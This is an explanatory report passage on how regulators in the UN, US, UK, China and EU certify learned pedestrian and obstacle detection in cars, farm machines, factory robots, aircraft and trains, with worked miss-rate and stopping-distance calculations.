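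The car's event recorder will not reveal such misses either. It must record the times of collisions, emergency manoeuvres and safe stops to within one second, but it is not required to record when the network first detected someone. At 50 km/h, an error of one second corresponds to 14 metres of travel, over half the car's stopping distance on a dry road. Anyone investigating a late detection would need the manufacturer's sensor logs.

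### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

Because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and press for recalls afterwards. The agency published the draft of GTR 26 for comment in January 2026. The US vote for the text does not by itself change what manufacturers must certify.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California issues permits in steps, from testing with a safety driver to testing without one and then to deployment. Of these systems, California's comes closest to legally requiring success at one stage before the next. But each test step requires a minimum distance, 50,000 miles for light vehicles, and driving that far proves little about rare conditions such as low sun on wet roads.

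In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate permission on top of type approval. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a named company then becomes responsible for how it drives. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves how to measure that standard to later rules. The government aims to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

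In China, a manufacturer needs government permission to sell a vehicle type. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two car models for conditionally automated driving, in which a driver must be ready to take over, and limited each to certain roads and speeds. China is also preparing a national rule for automated driving. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the rule builds on the draft of GTR 26 but contains additional and more detailed provisions. If these include fixed tests for perception, Chinese authorities would have firmer grounds for refusing approval than the UN text provides.

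### The dispute over numerical thresholds

The UN rules avoid what Sidley calls a "bright-line" metric, partly because automated vehicles differ too much for a single test method. A parking system at 10 km/h needs to detect people 2 metres away, while a car at 50 km/h needs to detect them at more than ten times that distance. A car with lidar and radar may also be safe even if its camera would fail a test on its own. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA argued in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that a safety case report would let manufacturers use alternative methods while giving the regulator a record to scrutinise.

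Another reason, according to Waymo's staff, is that industry and regulators have not yet agreed on what to measure. If a legal threshold were set too early and, like SMIRK's 93 per cent, had no link to an acceptable number of collisions, it would give manufacturers a target to train for without showing that the cars were safe enough.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argued in its February comments to NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. Manufacturers need such criteria to certify their vehicles, and NHTSA needs them to check compliance. The organisation also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where no authority has to approve them, and called for independent assessment. It wants manufacturers to report miles driven along with crashes so that crash rates can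 be calculated.

In the organisation's December 2024 survey, 59 per cent of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one. This is evidence of public support for such a test, but it doesn't establish that anyone knows how to design one. The comments contain no proposed miss rate or list of conditions.

Safety engineers also point out that a safety case can be valid, in that its conclusion follows from its premises, and still be unsound because a premise is false. For example, it may assume a 1 per cent miss rate in low sun when the true rate is 5 per cent. A sound case can also become unsound after approval if the roads, the weather or the software change. Auditors will not find a false premise by checking only that the argument is complete and the procedures are in order; they need test results that could contradict it.

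The arguments against a universal threshold are convincing, but they do not justify approving a system with no stated threshold. Regulators could require each manufacturer to declare a required detection distance and a maximum miss rate for every condition class in its ODD, and the number of independent encounters behind each figure. The authority could then draw its confirmatory tests at random from those classes. The EU's parking rules already require a similar declaration for object size. To avoid the same circularity, the authority would have to set the minimum standard, for example that every system must detect a small child in dark clothing.

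The UN text may still change in that direction. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety-case provisions on the agenda for the working group's next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

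## How farm machines, factory robots, trains and aircraft are approved

Fleets of off-road machines are rarely large enough to measure a miss rate in operation. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 field robots and each meets a person once a week. The fleet then has about 5,000 encounters a year, 50 of them in low sun if the share is again 1 per cent. At that rate, collecting the 3,000 low-sun encounters needed for a 0.1 per cent limit would take 60 years. Sites also differ more than roads do, so results from a barley field are weak evidence of how a machine will perform in an orchard.

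These machines have two advantages over cars. Many are slow, like the farm machine that needed 4.7 metres to stop when the car needed 23. Their owners can also often keep people away. The expected number of missed people per hour is:

h = e · r

Here e is the number of encounters per hour and r is the miss rate. A fence that cuts encounters from one an hour to one in 1,000 hours reduces h a thousandfold, even if nobody knows r. Approval off the road therefore relies heavily on limiting encounters, speed and conditions. For many machines, the manufacturer rather than an authority decides whether those limits are enough.

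### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots, driverless warehouse trucks and many field machines. It excludes tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor-approval law, but it does cover machinery mounted on them.

Manufacturers must assess the risks, meet a list of essential safety requirements and attach the CE mark. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, explains that they can usually follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give them a presumption of compliance. For most machines, the manufacturer's own declaration is enough.

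The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products, must always assess. They include vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Two of the categories concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system.

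The regulation requires these control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to record data on safety-related decisions and store it for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The regulation also requires that errors in the control logic never lead to a hazardous situation. No trained detector could guarantee this, but where the state of the art falls short of a requirement, the manufacturer need only come as close as possible to meeting it. Because the regulation sets no limit on how often a detector may miss a person, a notified body must judge without a numerical threshold whether the manufacturer has come close enough.

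Updates raise a similar difficulty. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. Planned retraining would not count, even if it doubled the miss rate at night, though a notified body that certified the original design may still have to review it.

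### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Developers normally freeze a network's weights before they sell the machine, and the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers frozen networks because their behaviour was learned and they respond to new patterns. The company sells assessments of this kind, so it has an interest in the broad reading. Mahler connects the term to self-learning and gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles with experience.

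The text of the regulation favours the narrow reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" over its life, and it mentions a "learning phase" during which the machine might change its own settings. A frozen network does not evolve or change its own settings after sale.

The purpose of the list supports the broad reading. A type of machine belongs in the group that requires outside assessment if it poses a serious risk and, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both problems affect a frozen pedestrian detector as much as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the question remains open.

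The answer probably matters less for a detector sold on its own, because it also belongs to another listed category, devices that detect the presence of persons. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, manufacturers of such products can declare compliance themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they need a notified body. Standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, so a learned detector sold separately would probably need outside assessment on either reading.

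If a manufacturer builds the detector into its own robot, the detector may not count as a listed protective device, because the regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently. If "self-evolving" also excludes frozen networks, the manufacturer could declare the whole robot compliant without an outside check of the detector. On the broader reading, which includes frozen networks, a notified body would have to examine the detector.

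The Commission's guide to the regulation may narrow the dispute. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, reports that the Commission is releasing the guide in parts, including a draft chapter on the safety of control systems. Until the dispute is settled, a manufacturer that wants to avoid the risk can treat a frozen detector as self-evolving and pay for the assessment.

### The machinery rules and the AI Act

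The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including data quality, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Until July 2026, many of these were due to apply directly to learned safety functions in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then moved machinery to a separate list to avoid applying two overlapping sets of rules to the same product.

The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the new wording. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the new requirements.

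The change could leave a gap of about 18 months. From January 2027, a notified body may have to assess a learned safety function under the general machinery requirements before the specific requirements on training data and robustness apply. The notified body can still ask for evidence on both, because the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable conditions.

### Tractors, dust and standing crops

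Makers of driverless farm machines can use the ISO 18497 standard. The four parts of its 2024 edition cover general design, systems that protect people and obstacles, the zones in which a machine may work by itself, and verification methods. For driverless mobile machines, EU law similarly accepts an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and animals, or both if the risk requires it.

A standard test object can be a poor substitute for a person. An early draft of ISO 18497 specified a barrel-shaped obstacle that machines had to detect. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise it, and in row crops 99.9 per cent of its detections were correct, but the network did not detect people. A machine using it could have passed the barrel test and then driven into a farm worker, so the test suited distance sensors but not learned perception.

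The American manufacturer Deere is extending the use of its driverless tractor one task at a time. In January 2022 it presented a version of its 8R tractor with six pairs of cameras. A neural network classifies each pixel in about a tenth of a second, and the tractor stops if it detects an obstacle. The farmer takes the tractor to the field, starts it and supervises it from a phone.

Deere began with tillage, where the soil usually has no standing crop. In January 2025 it presented a second version with 16 cameras, which judges distances further ahead and so can drive faster. It also announced an orchard tractor with added lidar to cope with dense foliage. These steps resemble dynamic certification, since each new task widens the permitted conditions. But Deere's launch announcements described how the tractor works and gave no miss rate for dust, low sun or any other condition, so outsiders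 can see the steps but can't check whether test results justified each one.

Starting with bare soil avoids a problem that no detector can solve. Suppose a camera is 3 metres above the ground and a child 0.9 metres tall stands in a crop 1 metre tall, with 0.4 metres of clear ground in front of her. The line of sight over the nearest plants reaches her at a height of:

z = 1 − (0.4 × 2)/x

Here x is the distance from the camera to those plants. The top of her head comes into view at 8.4 metres, but the camera sees her top 30 centimetres only within 2.4 metres. The farm machine in the earlier example needs 4.7 metres to stop. If its network can't detect her until that much of her is visible, the machine will hit her however well the developers train the network. They can slow the machine, fence the field or wait until after the harvest.

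Tillage raises dust, which a following wind can carry in front of the cameras. If the tractor then turns towards a low sun, the lit dust brightens the whole image. The Osnabrück test stand exposed sensors to farm dust, but one site cannot reproduce every soil and crop. A runtime monitor could stop the tractor when dust hides the view. Stopping is much safer in an empty field than on a motorway, so the developer can accept more false alarms.

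### Laser scanners and learned vision in factories

In a factory or warehouse, a safety laser scanner usually performs the protective function. It sweeps a laser beam through a plane, often a little above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. If anything enters a set area in front of the machine, the machine stops. The scanner also checks itself for faults and stops the machine if it finds one.

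Testers can certify this function because the scanner does not have to recognise a person. It responds in the same way to a leg, a box or a dropped coat. As with a light curtain, the specification can state exactly what the scanner must detect, including the darkest surface. Working indoors also avoids rain, fog and most low sun. The scanner still has a blind spot, since its beam may pass under a load that sticks out at chest height. A certificate for the scanner also does not prove that it is mounted correctly.

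Learned vision normally works outside this protective function. It can recognise a pallet from 10 metres away and steer around it, or slow the truck when a person is approaching. If the network misses the person, the scanner still stops the truck, so the developer can update the network without proving its miss rate, provided the scanner's stopping distance allows for the highest speed the network can command.

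That separation disappears if the network can cancel a stop. Suppose a developer programs the truck to keep moving when the network classifies an object in the protective area as a pallet. If the network mistakes a worker for a pallet, the scanner will no longer protect that worker. The network is now part of the safety function, even though the certified scanner is still in place.

A camera can be certified for safety without anyone certifying learned recognition. The safeVisionary2, a certified three-dimensional safety camera from the German manufacturer SICK, measures how long light takes to return and does not need a neural network to detect an obstacle. To certify a learned detector for the same job, assessors would also need its miss rate in each condition class.

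### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities examine a design before it enters service and require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel illustrate this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* with a hypothetical network that reads airport signs. If the network only reads a sign aloud to a pilot who can also see the sign, a failure has little effect and the lowest assurance level is enough. It needs a higher level if it can brake the aircraft, and one of the two highest if it guides an aircraft without a pilot.

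Under conventional certification, engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. They cannot do this with a neural network's weights, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean developed an approach called learning assurance. Engineers draw it as a W, with one V for training the network and another for putting it into the aircraft.

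For a network that detects runways, engineers first define the operating conditions, such as runway types, approach angles, weather and time of day. They turn these into data requirements, then check that the images are correct and cover the conditions. They train the network and test it on images it has not seen, which completes the first V. In the second V, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its output.

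Dmitriev and colleagues worked through the lowest level, freezing the network's weights and requiring "normal lighting conditions" and clear visibility. They used 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real frames from online videos. Even if the network missed nothing in 50 independent real frames, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent per frame. That might be acceptable when a pilot also reads the signs, but it would be far too high for an aircraft that relied on the network alone.

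EASA's AI roadmap begins with assistance for crews, continues with collaboration between people and machines, and reaches full autonomy only from 2035, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023). In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The European Union's 2026 amendments require the Commission to take account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements when it adopts aviation rules.

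### Xwing's runway detector

The most complete worked example of the approach comes from Xwing, a US company that was developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Durand and colleagues describe a network that marks the corners of a runway in a camera image. Other software uses these corners to calculate the aircraft's position and checks whether they make geometric sense.

In their example, the network may fail in at most one approach in 10,000. The target for a wrong position from the whole navigation system is one in 10 million. The network's target can be less strict because satellite positioning and radio landing beams also guide the aircraft. The case for treating these sources as independent is more convincing than it is for a car's camera and lidar, since glare that blinds the aircraft's camera has no effect on satellite signals.

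Xwing kept the certification data away from its developers. A separate team would run each version of the network on that data and report the general kind of failure, such as poor detection at long range, without handing over the failed images for training. The company also trained the network on every runway it expected to use. This is sensible when the aircraft may land only at listed airports, but it would invalidate a test of whether the network could recognise any runway.

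The 3,488 images in the certification set came from only nine flights. If each flight had one approach and the network succeeded on all nine, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 28 per cent. Directly demonstrating a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so its whole fleet could have recorded that many approaches in shadow mode in about 75 weeks. A target of one in a billion, which the same example sets for errors in the aircraft's pitch angle, would take 100,000 times as long.

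Xwing proposed estimating the rate from simulation instead. An algorithm tests the network at chosen distances and approach angles, fits a map of where the network fails, and uses the map to choose the next tests. It then weights the map by how often each condition is expected to occur, which is the continuous version of R = Σ p(c)·r(c).

To show what happens when a system misses the target, Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm after 33 iterations. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the target. They suggest that the applicant could meet the target by using the network only within 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) of the runway. Under their assumed distribution, about 18 per cent of the sampled points lie further away. For the restriction to work, those points would have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the failure probability.

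The calculation's unit also doesn't match the requirement, which applies to each approach. The algorithm draws distances at random, and every approach passes through all of them. A network that always failed in a narrow band containing 0.58 per cent of the sampled points would score 0.0058 but fail during every approach. The applicant would need to define how long a failure may last and then count whole approaches, as a car's developer needs to count encounters instead of frames.

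The restriction to short range is still reasonable. An aircraft flying at 90 knots takes 80 seconds to cover 2 nautical miles, which leaves time to compare the camera with other instruments. If they disagree, the aircraft can usually climb away and try again. But the sun's position can still vary at short range, and the published calculation varied only distance and approach angle. Xwing included sun and weather in its synthetic images, so an applicant could add them to the calculation, but this would require many more tests.

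### Driverless regional trains

Trains are far less able to compensate for late detection. A regional train travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres a second) that takes one second to respond and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 414 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide appears only 1.4 pixels wide to a camera with 20 pixels per degree. A lens with ten times the magnification would increase this to 14 pixels, but its view would be much narrower and could miss the track in a bend.

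If the train detects the person at 200 metres, it will still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reaches them. A human driver faces the same limit, and railways have never relied on the driver alone to protect people on the line. Signals keep trains apart, while fences, barriers and closed platforms keep people off the track. Driverless metros have operated for decades in tunnels and on separated tracks, but regional lines have level crossings and open platforms.

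The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, worked on a safety argument for driverless trains on such lines. The project started from known weaknesses of learned perception, such as training data that does not represent the real line. For each weakness, the developer must state a countermeasure and provide evidence that it works. An assessor can ask for the evidence on one weakness at a time, which makes the argument easier to challenge than a single accuracy score.

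The project developed its methods using recorded sensor data and simulation. It did not produce an approved driverless regional train, or show with data from trains in service that a network misses few enough people in all light and weather conditions. The list of weaknesses can also be incomplete, for example if nobody considered low sun reflecting off wet rails.

### Limiting the conditions

Each sector reduces the part of the problem that learned perception has to solve:

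| Sector | How it limits the conditions | What can defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Farms | slow machines, bare soil, closed fields | a visitor in dust or tall crops |
| Factories | indoor light, a scanner that stops for any object | a person outside the scanner's plane |
| Aviation | listed runways, short range, other navigation systems | a shared fault, or no room to climb away |
| Rail | fences, barriers and separated tracks | a person on an open crossing or platform |

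A manufacturer that relies on a limit has to test that limit rather than the network's performance in every condition, which is often easier. An inspector can check a fence in an afternoon, and a speed limiter works the same at noon and at dusk. The road rules also allow manufacturers to exclude conditions, but a city cannot keep children off its streets whenever the sun is low.

The benefit is smaller than it looks if the limit fails in the same conditions as the detector. Suppose a fence keeps out 99 per cent of the people who would otherwise enter a field, and most of those who still get in do so at dusk. If the detector misses these people at ten times the old average rate, the fence reduces missed detections by a factor of ten instead of 100. The developer therefore has to record when people get past the fence and test the detector in the light and weather at those times.
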